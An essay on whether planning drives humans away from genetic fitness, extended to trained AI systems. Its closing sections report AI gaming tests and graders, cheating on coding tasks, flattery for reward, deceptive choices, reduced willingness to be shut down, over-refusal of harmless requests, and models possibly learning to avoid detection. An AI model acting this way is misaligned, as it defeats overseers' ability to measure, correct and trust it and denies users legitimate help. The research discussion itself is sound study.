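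dynomight calls this reward hacking, a term from machine learning for collecting a reward without doing what the designers wanted to reward. He thinks that our ability to think and plan greatly increases it. To find out where evolution went wrong, he asks two questions. Did it break reproduction down into the right subgoals, and do people still pursue those subgoals? He takes seven subgoals from a psychological model published in 2010 and scores each from 0, if modern people ignore it, to 10, if they pursue it as strongly as their ancestors did.

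| Subgoal | Score | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Food, warmth and other bodily needs | 9.5 | People still avoid starving and freezing, but many eat badly |
| Safety | 9 | People fear violence and accidents, but handle uncertain risks poorly |
| Friends and family | 6 | Most adults could make more friends with moderate effort |
| Status | 10 | People seem as interested as ever |
| Finding a mate | 8 | Substitutes and other activities have reduced interest somewhat |
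| Keeping a mate | 8 | Divorce has declined since the 1980s, but nobody knows how tribal bands compare |
| Raising children | 7 | People go to great lengths to have children, but birth rates are falling |

He finds the average of 8.2 remarkably high. He concludes that people still follow the subgoals fairly closely, and that the main failure was in which subgoals evolved. For example, none of the seven would motivate a man to donate sperm.

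Even if these invented scores were accurate, their average would be misleading. Someone who pursued the first six subgoals at full strength but had no interest in children would average 8.6, which is higher than his estimate for real people, and would probably leave no descendants. In ancestral conditions the subgoals led to one another, because food kept people alive, status helped them find a partner, and sex produced a child. Contraception interrupts this sequence near the end, and success at the earlier steps can't make up for it.

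dynomight also considers the opposite diagnosis, that the subgoals are fine and people just don't care enough about raising children. This seems a better explanation of falling birth rates. Only a few men could ever have hundreds of donor children, but most couples in rich countries could have one more child than they do.

### Why the best option is often an extreme one

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2022) gives a more general reason to expect divergence. The best way to achieve a goal is often an extreme one, and goals that normally go together tend to stop doing so at the extremes. Tall people are usually heavier than short people, for example, but the tallest person in a country is probably not the heaviest. A person with few options can't get far from the ordinary range, where sex leads to children. Planning and technology add options, including ways to have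 plenty of sex without having children.

In a comment on the post, TurnTrout objects that this argument may prove too much. He imagines a copy of himself who differs from him only in valuing coffee at $40 a month, and asks whether their aims would really conflict badly as soon as one of them became much better at getting what he wanted.

They probably wouldn't, because the copy would buy his coffee and then spend everything else on the aims they share. Many human wants are limited in the same way. Most people who want children want about two, and they stop looking for ways to have more once they have them. The argument from extremes therefore applies less to people than to an agent whose wants have no limit. But even a limited want can lower fitness if the easiest way to satisfy it leaves out reproduction, as sex with contraception does.

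Soares also describes two offers that someone who wanted only copies of their genes would accept. In one, a surgeon removes your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and installs a mechanism that serves the same purpose by calculation. In the other, you die at once and something made of your atoms spends its existence spreading your genes. Most people would find both offers horrible. That is good evidence that they want things other than genetic fitness, but it doesn't show whether planning leaves them with more descendants or fewer.

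### Did planning make ovulation harder to detect?

If planning tended to reduce births in the past, natural selection may have worked against some kinds of planning. In 1979 the biologist Nancy Burley proposed that this is why ovulation is so hard to notice. Women show no obvious signs when they ovulate, whereas baboons change visibly. *Newsflash women threaten men* (2011) reports that Burley was puzzled that ovulation is hidden from women themselves, not only from men.

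*Self-Deception about Fecundity in Women* describes a later model of Burley's hypothesis, which begins when humans became intelligent enough to make decisions about their own fertility. Pregnancy brought risks and responsibilities, some of which a woman could avoid by having less sex on the days she thought were her most fertile.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that women who could feel themselves ovulate had four surviving children and women who couldn't had six. A gene that weakened the signs of ovulation would then leave one and a half times as many copies per generation as the alternative version. It would spread quickly even if it didn't make women want more children, because women who carried it would lack the information they needed to have as few as they wanted.

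This is a minority view. "Newsflash women threaten men" says that researchers often cite Burley's paper but have mostly lost sight of its main conclusion. "Is Low Male Fertility Adaptive?" names another 1979 proposal, by Alexander and Noonan, as the leading explanation. About 75% of randomly timed intercourse falls outside a woman's fertile days. If a man can't tell which days are fertile, he does better by staying with one woman than by looking for others who happen to be fertile, and the lasting bond gives her help with the children.

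The leading explanation has critics too. ASU News' *Competition among human females likely contributed to concealed ovulation* (2021) reports on a computer simulation suggesting that women evolved to conceal ovulation from one another rather than from men. In *Why did concealed ovulation evolve?*, one of the researchers behind this idea recalls doubting the older theory because she wondered how concealment could have evolved if women who advertised ovulation had an advantage in attracting men.

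It isn't certain how well ovulation is hidden. *Does scent attractiveness reveal women's ovulatory timing?* cites research, some of it disputed, in which people rated women as more attractive near ovulation. *Women's Estrus and Extended Sexuality* argues that women probably respond to the phases of their cycle without being aware of it. Both are compatible with Burley's hypothesis, because a woman can only plan around what she consciously knows, but they don't favour it over the others. Several of the hypotheses could be partly true.

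Women can now find out when they are fertile from charts, test strips and wearable devices. Some couples use this information to avoid a pregnancy and others use it to conceive, as the amplifier view predicts. If Burley was right, the women whose planning shaped human biology mostly planned to avoid pregnancy.

### When the thing wanted is a child

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, Kaj Sotala disputes that contraception shows people abandoning the goals they evolved with. Sexual desire was never enough to produce surviving offspring, since children need years of care. Parents in some foraging societies practise infanticide, which takes no technology and sometimes only neglect. People could therefore avoid raising children long before reliable contraception, so a separate desire to have and raise them must have mattered too. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which 22% of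 those polled neither had nor wanted children, which means 78% had or wanted them. He thinks people still have the same mixture of desires as their ancestors, and that modern life has changed only how they weigh them.

The main argument for the amplifier view is that a planner who wants the pleasure of sex can get it without having a child, but one who wants a child has to get one. The obvious ways are to conceive, go to a fertility clinic, or adopt, and the first two usually pass on the planner's genes.

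One of Sotala's commenters replies that an old desire can lead to entirely new behaviour. People have almost no choice about how to satisfy some drives, such as the urge to breathe, but they have to work out how to satisfy others, such as curiosity or the fear of death. No ancestral human could have eradicated a disease, for instance, but once people understood how diseases spread, very old motives led them to wipe out smallpox. Sotala answers that people in the distant past would easily have understood why anyone would want to do that.

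Both seem to be right, but fitness depends on what people do, not on whether their ancestors would have recognised the motive. The longing for a baby determines behaviour less tightly than the urge to breathe, but more tightly than curiosity. It fixes most of the result, but not how people get a baby or whose genes the baby carries.

Evolution may also have made people resist substitutes for a child, such as the parenthood pill mentioned earlier. The commenter who proposed the pill points out that some birds are much worse at this and neglect their own eggs to look after enormous artificial ones. The commenter guesses that once humans could examine their own desires and tell each other about shortcuts, they found too many for evolution to block one by one, so they evolved a general resistance to shortcuts in the areas that mattered most.

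This is speculation. People who want to raise a real child may need no special resistance to fakes, because a fake would not give them what they want.

### Two women and three inventions

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the two views fit together. Ada and Beth live in the same circumstances and differ only in how much they value sex and children. An active sex life is worth 10 to Ada and 2 to Beth. Raising a child is worth 2 to Ada and 10 to Beth, before subtracting 4 for the burden of raising it. Each woman can raise up to three children. If either has sex without contraception, she will have two children and then become unable to conceive without IVF.

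Each woman chooses the life with the highest total:

total = value of sex + value of children − costs

At first Ada and Beth can choose only between abstinence, which is worth 0, and sex without contraception. Sex is worth 10 + 2 × 2 − 2 × 4 = 6 to Ada and 2 + 2 × 10 − 2 × 4 = 14 to Beth. Both choose sex and have two children, so each passes on, on average, one copy of any given gene.

Then someone invents free contraception. Ada can now have sex without having children. That is worth 10 to her instead of 6, so she has none. Beth wants both her children, so she changes nothing.

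IVF then becomes available, but it lowers the value of each child conceived that way by 5. Ada isn't interested in it. A third child is still worth 10 − 4 − 5 = 1 to Beth, so she uses IVF to have a third.

Finally, adoption becomes possible, at an extra cost of 3. An adopted third child is worth 10 − 4 − 3 = 3 to Beth, compared with 1 from IVF, so she adopts.

| What is available | Ada's total | Ada's gene copies | Beth's total | Beth's gene copies |
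|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inventions | 6 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| Contraception | 10 | 0 | 14 | 1 |
| Contraception and IVF | 10 | 0 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Contraception, IVF and adoption | 10 | 0 | 17 | 1 |

Neither woman's total falls, because she can ignore an invention that doesn't help her, but the number of gene copies she leaves can rise or fall. A woman in the same circumstances who never plans and has sex without contraception leaves one copy, whichever inventions are available. From the second row on, planning means Ada leaves one copy fewer than that. Beth leaves half a copy more once she can use IVF, but this gain disappears when she can adopt.

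IVF raises the most copies either woman could leave from one to one and a half. Ada does exactly what she did before, but she is now one and a half copies short of her maximum instead of one.

The amplifier view describes both women correctly, since each uses every invention to get more of what she already values. The divergence view is right that getting better at pursuing an imperfect proxy tends to separate it from fitness once there are enough ways to get one without the other. A single invention is enough in Ada's case, while Beth's proxy is closer to fitness and keeps tracking it for longer. But Beth too ends up with fewer copies of her genes than she could have had.

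How soon Beth diverges depends on whether she cares about a genetic tie. Suppose that having a child who is genetically her own is worth an extra g to her. She will choose IVF over adoption if

g > cost of IVF − cost of adoption

which is 5 − 3 = 2 in this example. Many of the infertile patients described earlier said that a genetic tie was crucial to them, so their g may be well above the difference. Others would accept a donor for a modest saving. The threshold also moves with prices. If pregnancy and birth cost Beth 4, and she cared nothing for a genetic tie, adopting would be cheaper than conceiving. She would then adopt all three children and leave no copies.

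However, not everyone can adopt instead of giving birth. Each adopted child has two genetic parents, so if nobody gave birth, there would soon be no children to adopt. If many people were like Beth, children available for adoption would become scarce, and the cost of adopting would probably rise until some of these people went back to the clinic.

Whether divergence is the default therefore depends on how many people are like Ada and which inventions come next. Children are expensive, so there may well be more ways to save by not having them than by having them. But fertility clinics exist because people like Beth will pay for them. Planning itself doesn't determine which kind of invention will have the larger effect.

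### Children without DNA

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a future treatment that would stop even Beth's proxy from spreading her genes. It replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery. The child becomes immune to every illness and stays healthy for much longer, with no change in personality and no harmful side effects. They expect that many parents would be thrilled and some would hold out at first, but that nearly every child would eventually have the treatment if it proved safe and cheap. They conclude that people like having children and families but don't care about spreading their DNA.

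If this happened, parents would have everything they wanted from parenthood, but their children would carry none of their DNA. Adoption couldn't cause that in a whole population.

TurnTrout questions whether it would count as a failure. The history of selection fits the claim that evolution favoured copies of DNA as well as it fits the claim that evolution favoured copies of the information in DNA, in whatever form. The two have always gone together, so we can't tell from the past which was the target. A commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* makes the same point by listing possible targets, including copies in physical DNA, copies in physical DNA or in accurate simulations, and copies in anything that works like DNA. Each would have produced the history we observe, and the list could go on forever. Cannell, who wrote the post, thinks it is obvious that the information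 matters and not the material.

The answer depends on whether the new machinery preserves each child's genetic sequence, which Yudkowsky and Soares leave open. If it stores the sequence in a different chemical and passes it on to the next generation, the information survives and keeps spreading. If every child gets the same improved machinery, the parents' information is lost too, and the treatment fails by either standard. Parents who cared only about the child's health and happiness would accept both versions, while those who accepted only the first would care about something closer to their genes.

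Nobody has offered parents either version, so we can only guess what they would do. One man who commented on Soares's post said he did care whether his children had genomes. Cannell also objects to counting events that haven't happened as evidence that evolution failed. His critics answer that what people say they want today is evidence about their aims, even if the technology never arrives. That seems right, but stated wishes are weaker evidence than choices, as the hypothetical treatments offered to infertile patients illustrate.

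### A society that teaches fitness

Ada and Beth keep the same values throughout the model, but people can change their values by thinking about them. If planning only strengthens what people want, one way to bring them closer to genetic fitness would be to teach them to want genetic fitness.

One LessWrong writer imagined a god, no cleverer than we are, trying to do this. The god first makes people infertile as punishment for using contraception. This might eventually produce people who dislike contraception, but they would not necessarily care about their genes. Some people today choose to become infertile anyway.

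The god then tries culture. Every child learns genetics, calculates how closely related other people are, and grows up believing that inclusive fitness matters most in life. Parents and neighbours praise people who care about their relatives in proportion to shared genes. This could work better than punishment, because people readily adopt the values of those around them.

The writer thinks the result wouldn't last. If the god left the culture alone, it could change, as religions do. Individuals could also think about the ideal and reject it or interpret it differently. Someone might reason that because all living things descend from a common ancestor, the real duty is to increase the total amount of life. Some people would have followed the rules only for approval. The god could identify them by moving people to a society that despised fitness and seeing who kept their values.

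The case for divergence is somewhat stronger because planning can change which goals people pursue as well as how they pursue them, and few of the goals people adopt on reflection coincide with fitness. If a society began fully devoted to fitness, any change in its goals would move it away from fitness.

Ordinary societies start much further from fitness, so a change of values could move them in either direction. A couple who join the Quiverfull movement, for example, come to value having more children. In a comment on Soares's post, Alex Flint describes how people can acquire a goal by wrongly believing they already have it. He says many young adults think money is what they ultimately value, and over the years they act more and more as though it were. People might come to want descendants in the same way.

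A culture of large families can also survive a good deal of drift. If members marry each other, have n children per couple, and keep a share k of them in the group, the group multiplies by

k × n/2

in each generation. With 6.5 children per couple, it grows as long as more than 31% of the children stay. With 2.5 children, it needs to keep more than 80%. A group can therefore go on growing even if most of its children think about its values and reject them, provided the rest go on having very large families.

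dynomight thinks that culture accounts for much of the reproductive effort people still make. He expects that he would want children less if he had grown up where people considered babies gauche, and much more if he had grown up in a community that saw them as the purpose of life. If he is right, a person's reflective values may tell us more about their surroundings than about any general effect of reflection.

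### The success of the species or the share of the genes

Cannell rejects the claim that humans have diverged from fitness. In "Evolution Solved Alignment", he measures success by counting copies of the genes that define a species. He puts humans above 10,000 on a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1. He accepts that many individuals leave no children, but says this is normal, since in many species only a tiny fraction reproduce. In his view, only a very low score, such as that of an extinct species, would count as failure.

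He argues that if intelligence tended to make species stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species that died out, such as dinosaur or elephant cities, but we have found none. In the comments, he allows that intelligent species may be rare, in which case the lack of ruins is little evidence either way.

His critics reply that he has chosen the wrong measure. Natural selection favours a gene if it becomes more common relative to the alternatives in the same population, whether or not the population grows. A user called TekhneMakre illustrates the difference with two imaginary genes. Gene A helps its carriers reproduce slightly more than others, but every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the reverse. The table adds invented numbers to this example and assumes the population would otherwise stay constant.

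| | Gene A | Gene B |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring of carriers, compared with others in the same population | 10% more | 10% fewer |
| Effect on every member's offspring if all carry the gene | 20% fewer | 20% more |
| Change in population per generation if all carry the gene | 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 | 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 |
| What happens to the gene | It spreads to everyone | It disappears |

Gene A takes over, and the species then shrinks by 12% per generation. Gene B would have made the species grow by 8%, but it never spreads because its carriers always leave fewer offspring than their neighbours. B is the successful gene by Cannell's measure, but the measure that predicts what selection will do ranks A higher.

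Sotala gives a more realistic case from a biology textbook. In a population of fruiting bushes, some plants evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die until trees have replaced the bushes. But growing a trunk takes energy that could have gone into fruit, and the trees now shade one another, so the average plant has fewer offspring than before.

Cannell answers that selection also acts on larger groups. If gene A becomes too successful, the species that carry it may die out and be replaced by species with better defences against such genes. TekhneMakre accepts that this can happen, but thinks that complex things like brains come almost entirely from selection within species. He also objects that no search can ever fail if we declare whatever it produced to have been its goal.

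The two measures also give different results for people. Imagine a country where couples have four children on average, so the population doubles every generation. One couple plan carefully and have two. The species is doing very well, but the couple's genes have only kept their number while the population doubled, so their share of it has halved.

The critics' measure is better for judging whether planning brings a person closer to fitness. It lets us compare what the couple did with what they would have done without planning, while the rest of the country stays the same. That difference would hardly change the size of the human population. Cannell's measure is more useful for judging what planning has done for humanity as a whole. Planning made farming and medicine possible, and they have enormously increased the number of human gene copies. But they helped nearly everyone's children survive,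 so most of that gain cancels when we compare one person's share with another's.

Cannell and TekhneMakre continued the argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). Cannell argued that human brains have shaped the world for about 10,000 years, and that the world has done very well by evolution's standard. TekhneMakre replied that people pursued power and comfort for their own reasons, and that the extra gene copies were a side effect that may not last. Cannell considered this circular because it assumes a future that hasn't happened.

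TekhneMakre no longer thinks it makes sense to call humans misaligned with evolution's goals, because evolution doesn't plan and has no goals for the long-run future. He suggests calling an agent "selection-misaligned" if it was selected for one thing but tries to achieve another. The term applies to an agent's aims, whatever their results, so Ada and Beth are both selection-misaligned even before the first invention, when each leaves as many copies of her genes as she can.

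## What does the human case suggest about trained AI systems?

Developers train an AI system by rewarding results, much as natural selection favoured people who left descendants. Both sides of the argument about human fitness therefore draw conclusions about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if an AI cares about kindness only in the way people care about their genes, it will eventually invent something that undermines kindness as contraception undermined genetic fitness. It would then pursue a "pointless shadow" of what people want.

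Suppose a company trains an AI to help people, and the AI comes to value being thanked. While it can only answer questions, helping is the easiest way to get thanks. Once it can do more, flattery might be easier, and running millions of simple programs that print "thank you" might be easier still.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some AIs may care about people a little. But they think that even in the hopeful case, such an AI would use nearly all the resources in the universe for something pointless and perhaps keep a few humans on a small reserve, and they expect the actual outcome to be far worse.

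Cannell and Sotala find the same history encouraging. People learned to farm, fly and cure diseases, and most of them still want children. Cannell thinks that if AI served humanity as well as human brains have served human genes, the result would be wonderful. Sotala treats the human record as weak evidence that an AI's goals can survive a large rise in ability. He adds that an AI's goals might survive better than ours, because evolution gave people many competing desires, while developers could train an AI to care only about human well-being.

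### Need not, cannot and will fail badly

Some of this disagreement comes from treating different claims as one. In the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguished four of these claims. In the table, X is whatever training rewards, and Y is something that usually goes along with X.

| Claim | Byrnes's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. A system trained for X need not want X | True. Most people have never heard of inclusive fitness, and many who have still don't donate eggs or sperm |
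| 2. A system trained for X cannot want X | False. In a world this big, somebody almost certainly wants to maximise their fitness |
| 3. Without special precautions, it will fail catastrophically at X | It depends on how the system learns |
| 4. A system that wants Y instead will still do a lot of X | It depends on X and Y, and there are many cases where it fails |

The human case settles the first two claims about as well as an example can. It provides much less evidence about the third. Byrnes thinks people today are clearly not failing catastrophically at genetic fitness, though future people might. For the kind of AI he expects, he puts the chance of catastrophic failure at perhaps 50% and guesses Soares would say about 90%. He doesn't base his own estimate on evolution, because he doesn't expect AI training to resemble it closely enough.

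In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue, one character answers the third claim more optimistically by pointing out that engineers routinely train systems for very specific tasks and get systems that do them. That is true, but most of those systems have few options beyond the task, and the worry is about systems that have many.

Cannell disputes even the first claim, arguing that a Sumerian of 1000 BC who lived for the success of his children and kin wanted fitness as explicitly as anyone could at the time. Byrnes replies that this man wanted a Y, though one as close to fitness as we could reasonably hope for, so Cannell's optimism depends on the fourth claim. Pursuing this Y probably increased fitness in ancient Sumer, but in 20th-century Uppsala, children's greater success no longer led to more descendants. Byrnes expects X and Y to diverge further as an AI gains the power to invent new technology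 and reshape the world.

### Was fitness ever the target?

Sotala objects that fitness measures selection and was never its target. He imagines breeding moths because he likes pale ones. He lets all the palest moths breed, along with three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. The pale version of a gene leaves 45 copies for each copy in the parents, and the dark version leaves 32.5. These numbers are the fitness of the two versions, but he was choosing moths for their colour, and the numbers only measure how strongly he favoured pale ones.

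In nature, the favoured trait also keeps changing. Soot from factories gave dark moths better camouflage in English cities, and cleaner air later gave the advantage back to pale ones. A developer could reward the same thing throughout training, so Sotala expects an AI to be more likely to keep doing what its training selected.

A commenter replied that nature doesn't select traits at random. Birds ate the moths they could see, so the best colour changed while the standard remained survival and reproduction. Similarly, a program learning Go has to change its tactics as its opponents improve, but its aim is always to win. Sotala answered that training rewards the program directly for winning, whereas evolution gave people a collection of motives, only some of them closely connected with having children.

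The commenter seems right that something stayed constant, and Sotala seems right that it never became the single goal of a human mind. How far this applies to AI depends on the training. Companies usually reward a chatbot for several things at once, such as pleasing users, writing code that works and refusing dangerous requests. Sotala's argument requires training that is closer to rewarding only one thing, such as well-being or winning at Go.

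### Pope's objections

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope argues in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that evolution never trained a human mind directly. Genes set up how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding. Each person then acquires values from experience, and evolution can't adjust them. Pope compares evolution to someone who must land a plane at a particular airport by choosing the shape of its fuselage before take-off, without knowing where the airport is. AI training does adjust what a system has learned, by changing its weights, the numbers that store its knowledge and habits.

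He also points out that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not select for caring about it. An AI that learns from human writing will presumably have a concept of human values during training, and its developers can reward it for acting on that concept.

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope adds that ancestral and modern people are the products of separate training runs. A child born today learns its values from scratch in a world with ice cream and contraception. Comparing that child with an ancestor therefore doesn't show how one trained system behaves when its surroundings change.

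He thinks a developer could repeat evolution's failure only by making three mistakes together: building a learner whose rewards don't refer to human values, giving it billions of times more learning than the process that built it, and leaving it unsupervised. The billions come from a rough calculation that a brain updating itself twice a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution makes one.

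The point about separate training runs is weaker than it looks, because adults can also encounter an invention after their values have formed. Saraswati, the grandmother in Bihar who says she would have fewer children if she could choose again, would probably have used contraception if someone had offered it to her at 25, without any change in her values. She would have been one trained mind in a new situation, which is what people worry about with AI.

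### Understanding a goal without caring about it

Modern people know what genetic fitness is or can quickly learn, and most remain indifferent to it. So a capable mind can know what selection favoured in its ancestors without wanting it.

This doesn't refute Pope, because people learn the concept of genetic fitness when they already want other things, and nobody rewards them for acting on it. Honesty would be a fairer comparison, because parents explain it to children early and reward it for years. Many children grow up fairly honest, but they also learn when a lie is likely to succeed.

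An AI in training can form a concept of what its graders accept as well as a concept of what they want. Suppose graders judge 980 of 1,000 answers correctly, but in the other 20 cases reward a wrong answer and reject the right one. A model that always gives the right answer earns 980 rewards, while one that gives whatever the graders accept earns 1,000. Training therefore slightly favours the second model, even though both understand the intended goal. Pope's remedy is to avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He admits this isn't easy, since developers often use a reward function learned from examples and don't know exactly what it rewards.

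*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an online essay, recommends giving up the evolution analogy for all but the weakest lesson, which is Byrnes's first claim, because we now have AI models to study. The essay compares this to estimating how many people died in a particular war, where even poor reports from that war are better evidence than the average of past wars.

### The same model with more and less reasoning

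Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can switch this off or change its length. This lets them compare the same model in the same situation with and without deliberation, which is impossible with people.

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something. In one, a manager praises someone for a colleague's analysis, and the person praised would lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000 by telling the truth. When the models chose at once, they favoured the honest option about 80% of the time. Writing up to 64 sentences of reasoning first made them more likely to choose it, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. In earlier experiments, people tended to become less honest when they had time to deliberate.

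The written reasoning doesn't fully support the idea that the models talked themselves into honesty. When another model read the reasoning and guessed the final choice, it was right about 97% of the time if the choice was honest, but about 53% of the time, close to chance, if it was deceptive. Rewording the question or running the model again often turned deceptive choices into honest ones but seldom changed honest choices. Yuan and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts a model until it settles on its more stable answer, which in these models is usually the honest one. If so, reasoning might make a model with dishonest defaults more dishonest. The experiment measured only what models recommended, which may differ from what they do when they have a task of their own to finish.

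*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that more reasoning moved two models in opposite directions on questions about their own survival. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 said it was willing to let people switch it off in 47% of its answers, down from 60%. OpenAI's o3 gave the answers that researchers considered safe slightly more often, up from 72% to 76%. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any wish to survive, which may have been a stock reply that longer reasoning displaced.

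Researchers can also compare a model's conduct with values it has endorsed itself. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), the responses of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, matched its stated values 45% of the time when it answered directly and 42% when it reasoned first, so reasoning evidently didn't help.

### Does thinking help a model refuse?

*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) compared four versions of the language model Qwen3 with thinking switched on and off. Thinking made all four better at reasoning problems but also raised their rate of misaligned answers. However, a model that refused everything would do well on a test of harmful requests, so it helps to count both harmful requests answered and harmless ones refused.

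Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, did this with four models that anyone can download. They used 2,500 harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and 2,885 harmless ones, which it should answer. For each request they collected 32 responses with thinking and 32 without, and recorded whether most of each set were refusals. Depending on the model and the type of request, the result was the same with and without thinking for 70–97% of requests. Where thinking changed the result, three models became more compliant and the fourth refused more. None got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

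Whether the models would refuse was mostly settled before they wrote anything. A simple classifier, given a model's internal state at the first word of its reasoning, could predict the outcome with up to 88% accuracy. This fits neither view of planning well, because reasoning did not consistently lead these models away from the intended behaviour, nor did it do much to strengthen the tendencies they already had.

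Some developers train models to reason about written rules or safety before they answer, hoping this will improve their decisions. Ri and colleagues tested several training methods meant to encourage deliberation. These mostly made models refuse more requests, including harmless ones, without increasing the effect of the reasoning on the outcome. The models were fairly small, so a large company's own training might work better.

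### Cheating on tests

Cheating on a test is a closer parallel to contraception than any of these results, because it is a form of reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on Wordle and two other puzzles, each with built-in ways to cheat and five levels of difficulty. Most of the models cheated more as the puzzles got harder. An agent that compares the effort each option takes, as Ada does, would behave this way, since a shortcut saves more effort when the intended route is difficult.

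METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test has more than 100 programming tasks, which take a person from a few minutes to a day. METR uses the results to estimate how long a task the model can complete half the time, and for GPT-5.6 Sol this estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

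| Scoring of attempts that involved cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. But if a training process checked only whether the model passed each test, it would reward the model as in the last row, even though the developers wanted the abilities measured in the first row.

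METR did not compare the model with and without reasoning, so its results can't show that reasoning caused the cheating. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Still, a model has to notice a fault before exploiting it, and a model that reasons well is probably better at noticing faults.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because OpenAI would then probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. METR would worry more if a later model appeared much better behaved, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection.
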